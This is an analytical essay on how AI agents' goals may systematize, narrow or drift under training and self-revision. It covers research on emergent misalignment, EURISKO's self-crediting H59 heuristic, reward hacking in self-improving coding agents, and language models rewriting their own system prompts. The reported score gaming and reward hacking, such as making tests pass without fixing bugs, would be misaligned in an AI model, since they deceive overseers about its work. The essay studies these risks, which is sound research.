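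Other features of training favour simplicity. Networks trained by gradient descent tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. The tendency is the standard explanation of grokking, in which a network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly becomes much better on new examples after further training. Ngo's shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". Rewarding an AI for accurately describing its intentions before it acts might have a similar effect, if the AI came to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

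The balance between these pressures is hard to measure. Ngo notes that the distance between a network's old and new weights is a poor measure of how much its values have changed, because the network might keep most of its goals but change which are ends and which are means. An AI that valued honesty for its own sake might come to value it only as a way to gain trust, yet still be honest nearly all the time.

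Ngo gives two examples of where systematization might lead. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. The second change could be welcome, but he worries that people would find it hard to predict or detect either change.

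Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources, and its developers train it only in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward. If valuing money is simpler for the network to represent, the broader value may disappear. Something like this happens to people who start out wanting a successful career and end up wanting one particular job.

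Concretization and systematization change the scope of an agent's values in opposite directions, but both can simplify them. Ngo imagines an agent with N values that systematizes all but one of them into a single overarching value. The one left over then makes up a much larger share of the total complexity, so the agent could simplify its values a great deal by dropping it. Concretization might also make an AI safer. If an AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal that rarely affects its actions, it might be simpler for the network to lose the hidden goal and value the good behaviour directly.

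### Does conflict between values need fixing?

These pressures come from training. An agent that chose its own revisions would need some reason to want simpler values, and a commenter on Ngo's post doubted that it would have one. He asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake would rewrite itself to value W instead, even if W neatly generates all three. For example, an agent that cared only about Alice and Bob might pursue the growth of the whole economy as a convenient way of helping them, but it would check from time to time that they were better off. In his view, people come to value the economy for its own sake because they forget to check, and an ideal agent would never forget.

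Ngo replied that the agent's original values often aren't definite enough to check against. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms were well fitted to their environments. Darwin's theory changed that idea by showing it had never quite made sense. Similarly, a person with two moral rules may have no procedure for cases where they conflict. She can keep both rules and leave many cases undecided, or simplify them and risk changing them a lot. Ngo thinks highly capable minds would have ways to find and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

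Another commenter asked why this would need fixing, since people often just follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. He also asked what "don't make sense" means here. The consistency arguments are part of an answer, because someone who follows the stronger feeling can lose out through a series of trades, but they don't imply that the remedy should be simple.

A third commenter proposed that when two rules conflict, an agent could add an exception stating which one takes priority in that situation, which would make its values longer. Expert chess players seem to learn this way, replacing their early maxims about the value of each piece with finer rules full of exceptions. Someone objected that all these rules still serve the simple aim of winning, but an agent that is unsure what it wants has no equivalent aim for its rules to serve. When language models have edited statements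 of their own values, the statements have tended to get longer.

The commenter who defended X, Y and Z described one simplification that an agent should accept. Suppose a psychopath loves money and power, and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. He expects his other values to outweigh the thrill every time, so he might as well condition himself out of the urge and stop wasting thought on it. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, deleting a value that never affects a decision counts as a harmless rewrite. However, the deletion shortens the agent's goals without changing what it does, and it relies on the agent's prediction that the value will never matter. That prediction could be wrong in circumstances the agent didn't foresee.

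### Values that bargain

Shard theory, the view of the mind as a set of learned drives that bid for plans, suggests that several of an agent's values would survive reflection. Quintin Pope, a researcher who helped develop the theory, set out a version of this argument in reply to nostalgebraist's question about why an AGI would have a fixed goal. He starts with a person whose values include not stealing, not killing and being nice. These values give her little help in choosing a charity, so she considers adopting classical utilitarianism, under which she would give wherever the money would most increase total happiness.

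Utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing, where she didn't need guidance. Pope therefore expects her existing values to bargain over where it should apply. She looks for familiar situations in which utilitarianism would conflict strongly with her other values. Each time she finds one, she can amend utilitarianism, stop applying it there, or give it up. She might end up with rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules instead of single acts, or use the principle only for charity, and either way she has more values than she started with.

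Pope thinks any system that learns values would tend to do something like this. He distinguishes it from bargaining, which is a search for better trade-offs among the values an agent already has. If the bargaining parts were rational enough, he expects they would agree on a policy that makes the whole agent act as though it had one utility function. His account is therefore compatible with coherent preferences, but it gives no reason to expect them to be simple.

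Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its supporters underestimate how much bargaining can change an agent. A coalition of values might leave some other values with almost no power. For example, a person might begin by valuing honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful.

Whether Pope or Ngo is right about this person depends on when she notices the conflict. If she considers useful lies before she adopts utilitarianism, she can make an exception for honesty. If she first considers them after organising her life around utilitarianism, she may see her reluctance to lie as a bias to overcome. Pope's process protects a value only if the agent notices the conflict before committing to the principle, so a fast search for conflicts would preserve more values than a slow one.

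Kokotajlo also considers an agent that keeps several goals by switching between them according to its circumstances. A company might maximise profit in ordinary times but turn to disaster relief if people around it were begging for help. If it were balancing the two goals instead, it would give some of its profits to relief elsewhere or prepare for disasters in advance. Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely such switching was to feature prominently in the goals of an imagined future AI, and gave it 80%, 90% and 80%. They gave 40%, 90% and 80% to goals that the AI weighs against each other in all circumstances. These are guesses, and the forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain, but they clearly do not expect a single simple goal.

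### Simple goals and simple behaviour

An agent with many values can behave as if it had only one. Suppose an agent has three values with weights of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and 100 units of some resource to divide among them. If returns are linear, so that every extra unit does a value as much good as the last, the agent maximises:

U = 1.0x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.8x₃

A unit spent on the first value always adds 1.0, more than it could add anywhere else, so the first value gets all 100. If returns are logarithmic, each extra unit does less good than the one before:

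U = 1.0 ln x₁ + 0.9 ln x₂ + 0.8 ln x₃

An extra unit for a value with weight w and share x now adds about w/x. The agent does best when this is equal for all three, because otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one to another. The shares are then in proportion to the weights, and the first value gets 100 × 1.0/2.7, or about 37. Returns between these two cases give intermediate results:

| Returns on x units | First value | Second value | Third value |
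|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, x | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly linear, x to the power 0.9 | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Square root of x | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| Logarithmic, ln x | 37 | 33 | 30 |

The agent has the same three values and the same weights in every row. With linear returns, it would turn to the second option if the first became unavailable, but someone who watched it only before then might conclude that it cared about a single thing. The smaller values get nothing when returns are exactly linear, but they get a share if returns diminish even slightly.

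A simple goal can also produce complicated behaviour. "Win the game" is a short description of a chess player's aim, but people have written many books about openings alone. An agent trying to "maximise the total happiness of all minds" could work on anything from medical research to constitutional law.

### Molecular squiggles

The best-known prediction of a simple outcome is Yudkowsky's molecular paperclip, which many writers now call a squiggle so that readers don't picture actual paperclips. The entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the original machine's utility as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so its returns never diminish.

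Yudkowsky argues for small objects because he thinks that, under a wide variety of utility functions, each object of the right kind scores a point. An agent with a fixed amount of matter then gets the most points by making each object as small as it can be while still counting. He compares this to buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, which leaves money for more fun later. He regards molecular size as an obvious guess that could be wrong in many ways, and says that nothing later in his argument depends on it. Asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to value squiggles above all, he said about one in four, and added that he had never considered the question before.

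Yudkowsky's answer referred to superintelligences that spend most of their resources on squiggles, and such an agent could still have many other values. Suppose an agent divides its resources between everything else it cares about (x) and squiggles (y):

U = 1,000 ln x + y

When the agent has already spent x units on everything else, another unit there adds about 1,000/x, while a unit spent on squiggles always adds 1. With fewer than 1,000 units, the agent makes no squiggles. With a million, it spends 1,000 on everything else and 999,000 on squiggles. A minor value with linear returns could therefore go unnoticed while an AI was weak and take 99.9% of its resources once it was powerful, even though its goals hadn't become any simpler.

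Ngo's first of two reasons to doubt that systematization would end in squiggles is that AIs may be conservative about their values. An AI would begin with goals related to its training tasks, so squiggles would seem alien and undesirable to it. If it were about as conservative as a person, it would hesitate to let its values change so radically. Ngo expects early AGIs to be more conservative than humans, because human brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks and so need simplicity more.

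How much protection this gives depends on whether the agent measures each change from its current values or its original ones. Suppose each step towards squiggles removes 10 units of complexity, and the agent's dislike of a change, in the same units, is 4 times the square of the number of steps. It would refuse to take five steps at once, because that would remove 50 units of complexity but its dislike would be 100. It would take a single step, which removes 10 units and has a dislike of only 4. If it then measured the next step from its new values, it would take that one too, and after five such steps it would have made the change it had refused. If it measured every change from its original values, it would stop after one step, because the second would remove another 10 units but add 12 to its dislike.

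Ngo's second reason is that squiggles may not be especially simple. Even a superintelligence would model the world at many scales, with concepts for minds and societies as well as molecules. With these concepts, "maximise intelligence" or "maximise power" would be fairly short to state and much closer to the AI's original values. Ngo thinks "maximise human flourishing" might not be much more complex. This is a good reply to anyone who expects squiggles because they are simple, but it doesn't answer the argument from counting, in which the AI can settle on squiggles because each one takes few resources to make.

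### Does training favour the broader disposition?

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether training produces broad dispositions more readily than narrow ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery that started this research. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples containing only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected.

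The training data fitted at least two dispositions. The model could have learned only to write insecure code, or it could have learned to be harmful in general. According to a 2026 study led by Anna Soligo, the general disposition is much easier for a model to reach, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model learn bad advice in one subject without misbehaving in others. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for a run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another but behaved better on other subjects. The largest such advantage was small and shrank steadily as they added test questions, so they found no run that meaningfully met this standard. They varied only the step size and never rewarded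 the model for staying the same on other subjects. Their result suggests that models don't easily learn the narrow solution by chance, but it doesn't show that no training method could produce it.

Domingues and colleagues tested the effect on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and used 3,202 questions to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out questions on the subject a model had trained on, to avoid counting what it learned about that subject as broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so their results don't show how much outcomes vary by chance between runs.

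These experiments suggest that models tend to generalise, but they don't all seem to acquire the same simple disposition. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly identical overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had worsened. They also cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. If every model had learned just to "be bad", the differences between datasets should have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment also varied between questions, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73 to 99.

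Some of the change may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training rather than learning something new. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using the most downvoted answers in one dataset and the most upvoted in another. Both datasets produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. The upvoted answers were presumably good, so forgetting may explain part of the effect. A model that forgets how to behave well in many areas will look as though it has adopted a broadly bad disposition.

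The clearest evidence that the disposition is simple in the network's own terms is that small changes can produce it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with the simplest possible kind of adapter (a small set of extra weights) on just 9 layers of a model. Other researchers have traced the effect to a "toxic persona" that the model had already learned from human writing. If that is right, becoming a villain could be a small change for a model with a concept of villains, even though a full account of how villains behave would be very long. Domingues and colleagues caution that the competing explanations rest on different models and data, and that nobody has yet settled why narrow training generalises so broadly.

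In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can also depend on superficial features of the data. They alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad and good financial advice, and tested it by sampling 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice failed to bring it back. But the examples of good advice were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They also saw little change in how the models handled openly harmful requests, so even the broad disposition had limits.

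The maze network generalised differently, learning to look for cheese only after it had reached the corner. So training can produce a goal that is broader than its designers wanted, or one with an unwanted condition. Neither system compared its old goals with the new ones and chose between them. GPT-4o had no chance to refuse the insecure code, whereas an agent that revises itself could foresee how training on the code would affect its other values and refuse to do it.

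One commenter told Ngo that his account described the changes training makes to a model better than those the model might make by reflecting on itself. Ngo answered that people's values seem to change in much the same way when they reflect, and asked why an AI's would be different. The commenter replied that an AI with sudden access to its own workings might change its values for idiosyncratic reasons, without the safeguards people have. Ngo had already described an intermediate case, in which a model works out which new values would best systematize its old ones and arranges for training to write them into its weights. Such a model could be more conservative than gradient descent, because it could reject changes it disliked. It could also be far less conservative, because an agent that edits itself could replace all its values at once, while gradient descent changes them gradually.

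## What happens when each revision is judged by the goals it produces?

An agent that edits its own values needs a rule for when to stop, and the obvious one is to stop when it no longer wants to change anything. The agent applies this rule using the values it has at that point, so its original values have no direct effect on which values it ends up with. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties* (2018), Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of rule local and argues that it places no limit on how far an agent's values can move or how bad they can become.

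### Local stopping rules

Armstrong is mainly interested in methods for working out what people would value if they thought longer. People haven't considered every situation, and experience changes them, so he doesn't think "current human values" amount to a definite goal. Some process has to fill in the rest, and he worries about where it would stop.

One of his examples is a group of lotus-eaters, who pursue pleasure until they reach a contented stupor and have no wish to wake up. Another concerns copies of human minds running on computers. Competition pushes them to become more efficient, and they give up more and more of their identity until nobody is left to object. An AI that learns its values from a person's answers also stops when the person gives a final answer, which it could get by trickery or force. Each of these processes could end the same way regardless of what the people involved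 valued at first.

Mistakes make the problem worse, according to *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. Suppose a woman is revising her moral views until they are consistent. If a mistake leaves them inconsistent, she keeps working and may correct it. If a mistake makes them consistent, she stops and never finds it. For example, she might want both to preserve traditional cultures and to protect individual freedom, which are difficult to balance. If she drops one of these values, the difficulty disappears, and her remaining values give her little reason to restore the one she dropped.

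### The number game

Armstrong illustrates this kind of drift with a two-player game. Each player names a number from 0 to 1,000,000, and both start at 1,000,000. The player with the higher number receives that many euros, and the other receives two euros more than that. They take turns changing their numbers until neither wants to change. If both are greedy and look only one move ahead, Armstrong expects one to drop to 999,999, the other to reply with 999,998, and so on until one is at 1 and the other at 0. With a larger starting number, they could lose any amount.

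The payoffs need a small repair. If each player's payment depends on his own number, the second player already receives €1,000,000 and would receive exactly the same after dropping to 999,998, so he has no reason to move. *Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* describes a similar game without this flaw. The players name amounts in pounds and pence, both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher amount pays the other 2p. If they start at £1,000,000 and keep undercutting each other by a penny, the payments are:

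| Move | Lower amount named | Player who just moved | Other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 | £1,000,000.00 |
| 1st | £999,999.99 | £1,000,000.01 | £999,999.97 |
| 2nd | £999,999.98 | £1,000,000.00 | £999,999.96 |
| 3rd | £999,999.97 | £999,999.99 | £999,999.95 |
| 50 millionth | £500,000.00 | £500,000.02 | £499,999.98 |
| Last | £0.00 | £0.00 | £0.00 |

The first move gains a penny for the player who makes it, and almost every later move gains 3p compared with not moving. By the third move, both players have less than they started with. They stop only when both have named £0.00, because that is the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing alone. Players who started at £10 would also end at £0.00.

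The game differs from goal revision in two ways. The players want money throughout, whereas an agent revising its goals changes the standard by which it judges the next step. The players also lose because their rivalry pushes every move in the same direction. Armstrong's argument requires some pressure on an agent's values, though a very mild one is enough. Otherwise, the values might keep changing without getting steadily worse.

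### "Mahatma Armstrong"

Armstrong had already told a story about an agent whose standard does change. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, was criticising coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong imagines applying this to himself:

1. He wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself care more about other people.
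2. His second self becomes a perfect utilitarian towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. The third sees no good reason to put humans above animals, and cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth can't say exactly where sentience begins, so he extends his concern to all living things.
5. The fifth finds the boundary of life just as vague, because of cases like viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
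6. The sixth reflects that anything might be beautiful to someone, and makes himself value everything.
7. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He doesn't think the seventh self's values gain any legitimacy from having developed out of his own, since torture could also change his values. If there is a large conflict, he wants his original values to take priority.

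Yudkowsky replied with a joke in which an AI accepts the story as an example of what not to do, then asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule it broke. Other commenters disagreed about the answer. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" doesn't specify any single change. Another objected to the fourth, because a vague boundary doesn't make all living things equally sentient. A third accepted everything up to the sixth step, but pointed out that someone who values everything for its own sake still has to weigh some things against others before destroying them.

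One commenter continued the joke. The human asks the AI to make him smarter so that he can find the bad step, which means he would have to revise himself before he could judge revisions. The AI then asks him for a rule that distinguishes safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

The commenters also disagreed about whether the first self should have a veto. One compared Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who rejects an argument for giving black people rights because the same argument would lead to rights for women. The commenter thought people shouldn't reject a conclusion before going through the reasoning, because their own values might imply something that surprises them. Armstrong thinks that if an end result is good, we should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable. His test would stop the seventh self, but it would also let the eighteenth-century man keep his prejudices. Accepting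 every plausible step would make the man give them up, but it wouldn't stop the seventh self.

Armstrong suggested counting how many end points a process has. If there are few, the process determines the outcome more than the starting values do. With ten trillion starting moralities and a thousand end points, for example, an average of ten billion moralities would lead to each one. He thought such a process would clearly be flawed. Another commenter asked why, since most searches have fewer acceptable results than possible starting points. Students who begin with different wrong answers to a sum should all end with the same right one. But nobody can check a morality as independently as a student can check a sum by counting.

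### A pill taken 1% at a time

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines that Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that made him a murderer, but would accept the same money for a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to kill. Gandhi accepts the second pill because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could save lives by giving the money to charity, and Alexander then makes him the same offer again.

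Suppose that any version of Gandhi is comfortable becoming up to five percentage points less reluctant. The original Gandhi would take five pills and want to stop at 95% reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he is comfortable going down to 90%. The Gandhi at 90% is comfortable with 85%, and so on down to zero. Gandhi accepts each pill because he has already taken the earlier ones when he judges it, even though the original Gandhi would have refused to take all hundred together.

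Gandhi would also refuse the first pill if he foresaw the rest, as would the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model. The slide therefore happens only if the agent considers each pill separately, like the players who look only one move ahead. But refusing the first pill means giving up money he could have taken almost safely. Alexander suggests that he take five pills and commit to stopping there, for instance by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The commitment has to be strong, because once Gandhi is at 95%, he would rather set the limit at 90%.

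Alexander notes that time can have the same effect as the pill. A man who means to go to bed at midnight decides to play a computer game for ten more minutes. At ten past twelve he makes the same decision for the same reason, and he is still playing at sunrise. He knows roughly what harm playing all night would do him, as Gandhi knows what a hundred pills would do. Like the first Armstrong, who had no obvious way to foresee the seventh, an agent that revises its values may not know where its revisions will lead. It isn't told how much each one will change its values, and it can't be sure which ones it will consider next.

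### The chance of getting stuck

If an agent can't foresee where its revisions lead, we can treat the outcome as partly a matter of chance. Let pₖ be the probability that the kth revision puts the agent in an absorbing state, given that it hasn't entered one already. The probability that it has entered one after n revisions is:

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The result depends on whether the risk falls as the agent goes on, and how fast:

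| Revisions | Risk stays at 1% | Risk is 1% ÷ k | Risk is 1% ÷ k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 95% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 13% | 1.6% |

If the risk is 1% divided by the square of the revision number, the total never reaches 2%. In general, an agent is certain to get stuck eventually only if its risks add up to infinity. The middle column also meets this condition, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the agent would need about 10⁴³ revisions to have a 63% chance of getting stuck. We may therefore learn nothing about any period that matters from a proof that an agent will eventually get stuck.

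The first column applies only if the agent's revisions stay as dangerous as the early ones. That requires the agent either to learn nothing useful about which changes are traps or to face new traps as fast as it learns to avoid old ones. An agent that keeps gaining abilities might face new traps that fast, because each ability lets it make changes it has never tried.

The state must also be one that the agent can't leave, since an apparent end point could be temporary. Kaj Sotala, in a comment on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, doubts that values ever settle permanently. He thinks of them as adaptations to an environment that includes a society and its culture, so as long as those keep developing, values will too. Another commenter imagines an agent that stops reflecting because it has little time left and would rather act on the values it has. If it then learned that it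 had much longer, it would have a reason to start again.

An agent could also control its risk deliberately. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces Schmidhuber's demand for proof with a statistical test of each proposed change. The system has a fixed limit on its total risk of error and allots part of it to each test. A designer who accepted a 2% risk in total might allow 1% for the first change, 0.5% for the second, and half as much again for each one after that. If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays within the limit. The method doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements, and the tests become harder to pass as the allowed risk shrinks. It also requires a fixed measure of improvement. An agent that is still deciding what it wants has none, so it can't use the test to choose between two possible goals.

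None of these calculations describes the state in which the agent gets stuck. It could be the lotus-eaters' stupor or a long and humane moral code with an answer for every case. To predict a simple end point, we need a reason to think that revisions would lead to simple states more easily than to complicated ones.

If dropped values rarely return, that would be a reason to expect an agent's goals to become simpler. Suppose an agent has ten values and each has a 1% chance of disappearing at every revision. If lost values never return, it will have an average of 3.7 left after 100 revisions and about 0.5 after 300. If each lost value also has a 1% chance of returning at every revision, the average settles at five. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how often an agent recovers or adds values. Human values do sometimes fade without contradicting anything. One commenter's example is honouring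 one's ancestors, which he thinks most Westerners have largely stopped doing because it takes effort and the ancestors don't complain. But the same societies have acquired new values, such as concern for wild animals.

### When an agent can rewrite its own score

The case for a simple end point is stronger if the agent scores each new goal by that goal's own standard, as the hedonistic agent does when it sets its utility function to the constant 1. No other goal can score higher, so the agent never has a reason to change again, and this goal has an extremely short description.

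*EURISKO* (1983), by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes an early AI program that had a version of this problem. The program discovered new rules of thumb, or heuristics, partly by applying its existing heuristics to each other. It worked in fields including number theory, chip design and a naval war game. Each heuristic had a score called its Worth, which reflected how useful the program had found it.

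One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly rose to nearly the maximum Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it was so good. When they watched it closely, they found that after the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

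Access to the score mattered because EURISKO could correct a bad revision when the revision had no effect on the records used to judge it. For example, EURISKO once tried to make a successful heuristic apply more widely by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were often met, but it was useful no more often than the old one. EURISKO detected this from its records, deleted the new version, and wrote further heuristics to avoid similar mistakes.

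EURISKO also produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-written heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This was a short and destructive end point, but the heuristic applied to itself and was one of the first it deleted. H59 could last because nothing it did lowered its own score.

H59 shows how a search for high scores can find a short trick that earns them without doing the work. EURISKO had no single goal for H59 to replace, and the program went on making real discoveries in other fields, so H59 should not be treated as a goal that took over the program. Whether such a trick would come to control an agent depends on how much of the agent's behaviour the score controls.

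Modern coding agents that rewrite themselves also rely on scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) starts with one agent, built on a language model that stays fixed. The system repeatedly picks an agent from its archive, has it add a feature to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. The agents can't edit the process that chooses among them. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system's score on one set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

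Keeping the scoring code out of an agent's reach, as Lenat did, stops the agent from rewriting its score but not from fooling the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that systems that improve themselves against a fixed measure are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. An agent asked to fix a bug might make the test pass without fixing the bug. One newer system keeps a rewrite only if it also does well on a hidden evaluation. The Red Queen system lets its evaluators change along with its agents, but it accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against known right answers.

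These precautions work best for tasks like programming, where people can establish the right answers independently. An agent that is unsure what to value has no such answers to check against. It could test a new goal against judgements it is already confident about, such as that torture is wrong, but it would have to prevent the revision being tested from changing those judgements.

### Distance and badness

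Sotala also objects to inferring that values are bad because they have moved far from where they started. In the discussion of *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, he imagines a person's values as a point with a hundred coordinates. The first ten represent things he cares about deeply, such as reducing intense suffering, and the other ninety represent things he is willing to see change. If only the ninety change, his values can move any distance without becoming bad by his present standards. He values nature, literature and democracy, but he wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced them with something he couldn't understand, as long as they were happy and didn't suffer much.

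A reply in the same discussion proposes measuring distance by what the original values lose. Let U be a person's original values, and V the values that might replace them:

d(U, V) = (U achieved by an agent that maximises U) − (U achieved by an agent that maximises V)

Suppose U counts only lives free of intense suffering, and an agent devoted to U would achieve 100 units (the numbers here are invented). A second agent shares this aim but also spends some resources on a form of art nobody today would recognise, and achieves 97. A third loves literature and democracy as people do now but is indifferent to suffering, and achieves 20. The second agent is at a distance of 3 and the third at 80, although the third would seem much more familiar.

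A large distance on this measure is, by definition, bad according to the original values. But the measure works only if those values are definite enough to give every future a number. The reply says this assumption is false for people, and it is also false for an agent with ill-defined goals. Another commenter points out that the resources needed to produce things matter too. Two agents might value human lives equally, but one might choose a future with no humans because, in its world, some other source of happiness takes a millionth of the resources. So we can't tell how far apart two agents' values are just by comparing the futures they choose.

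Sotala is right that values can drift a long way without becoming terrible. But a local stopping rule doesn't protect the ten coordinates he cares about, because an agent that has lost one of them no longer counts the loss as a reason to go back. His view also implies that someone who wants to prevent harmful drift can concentrate on a few important values and let the rest change.

A different commenter argues that these end points would be bad even if they weren't stable, since a future that alternated forever between lotus-eaters and minds without identities would be about as bad as either one alone. This is a fair point about what we should fear, but stability still affects how long a bad state lasts. An agent that is still revising its values might leave a bad state, which is impossible once it reaches an absorbing one.

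### Why don't people end up this way?

People revise their values throughout their lives, and most of them don't become sociopaths or idle pleasure-seekers. Children might be dismayed to learn that they will grow up to care more about work and less about play, but few adults think growing up was a disaster. One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* used this example to parody Armstrong's worry. Another replied that adults mostly care about work because they have to, so their deeper values may have changed less than it seems.

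The social pressure that Armstrong credits with keeping people from becoming sociopaths also means that human revision is rarely local. A man who convinces himself that cruelty is fine still has to deal with a family, an employer and the police, who judge his new values by their own. They may change his mind, and even if they don't, they can limit what he does. The equivalent in the number game would be an onlooker who could stop either player from going below £900,000. People therefore aren't a clear counterexample to Armstrong's claim, which is about revisions that only the agent judges.

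People also make far fewer revisions than a machine might. Suppose a person has a 0.1% chance of getting stuck at each major change of outlook and goes through ten such changes in a lifetime. About 1% of people would end up stuck, and others might take them for ordinary fanatics. An AI that made 1,000 revisions at the same risk would have a 63% chance of getting stuck. Even if long-running surveys found that people's values were very steady, they couldn't rule out a 0.1% risk per change. They also wouldn't show how people would change if they could edit their values directly, without having to live with anyone who objected.

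Humans can revise their values for decades without arriving at a final goal. This gives some support to nostalgebraist's doubt that capable minds need fixed goals, and to Sotala's view that values may have no end point. But the evidence applies mainly to agents that live among others of roughly equal power. A dictator is closer to the case Armstrong worries about, because the people around him may be too frightened to tell him that he has changed.

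## What do language models do when they can rewrite their own values?

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they can edit their own instructions. Most of these experiments concern the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation, which a developer usually writes. A model that writes its own system prompt can change part of its goal structure, but the rest is in its weights, which these experiments don't change.

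### Fifty-four runs from an empty prompt

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave each of six models an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it. At each step, the model read the current prompt, drafted a new one, and tested the draft by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft as its system prompt. It could then adopt the draft, abandon it, or end the run by declaring that no further change would help. Whenever it adopted a draft, it left a note for the next step explaining what it had changed and why.

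The models worked under three different instructions. The "freedom" instruction told a model that it had no assigned goal and could do anything with the tools, including nothing. The "happiness" instruction asked for a happier version of itself, and the "improvement" instruction asked for a better one. In both cases the model had to decide what the word meant. Each model did three runs under each instruction, and most runs had a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the number of runs in which a model declared itself finished:

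| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total | Average final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |
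| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 | |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction. With three runs in each cell, the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is much more reliable than the smaller differences. Grok-4's improvement runs ended early, at version 18 or 19, because they hit a limit on text length. The companies that run these models may also add hidden instructions, so some of the differences may not come from the models themselves.

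The instruction still made a difference for some models. GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no assigned goal, and never stopped when it was trying to become happier. A model asked to become better or happier always has a reason to make another change, whether or not its values are settled. According to the thesis about ill-defined goals, an agent will keep revising because its goals are unsettled, but in this experiment much of the pressure to revise may have come from the request.

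### Ways of not stopping

To see whether the 20-step limit had stopped GPT-4o too soon, Stroganov let one of its improvement runs continue to version 101, and GPT-4o still hadn't said it was finished. For most of the run the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but typically about 30% of its distinct words were new at each step. Version 50 had the same eight sections as version 49 with different adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced" and "Pioneering" for "Innovative", though GPT-4o described the change in its note as a remarkable evolution.

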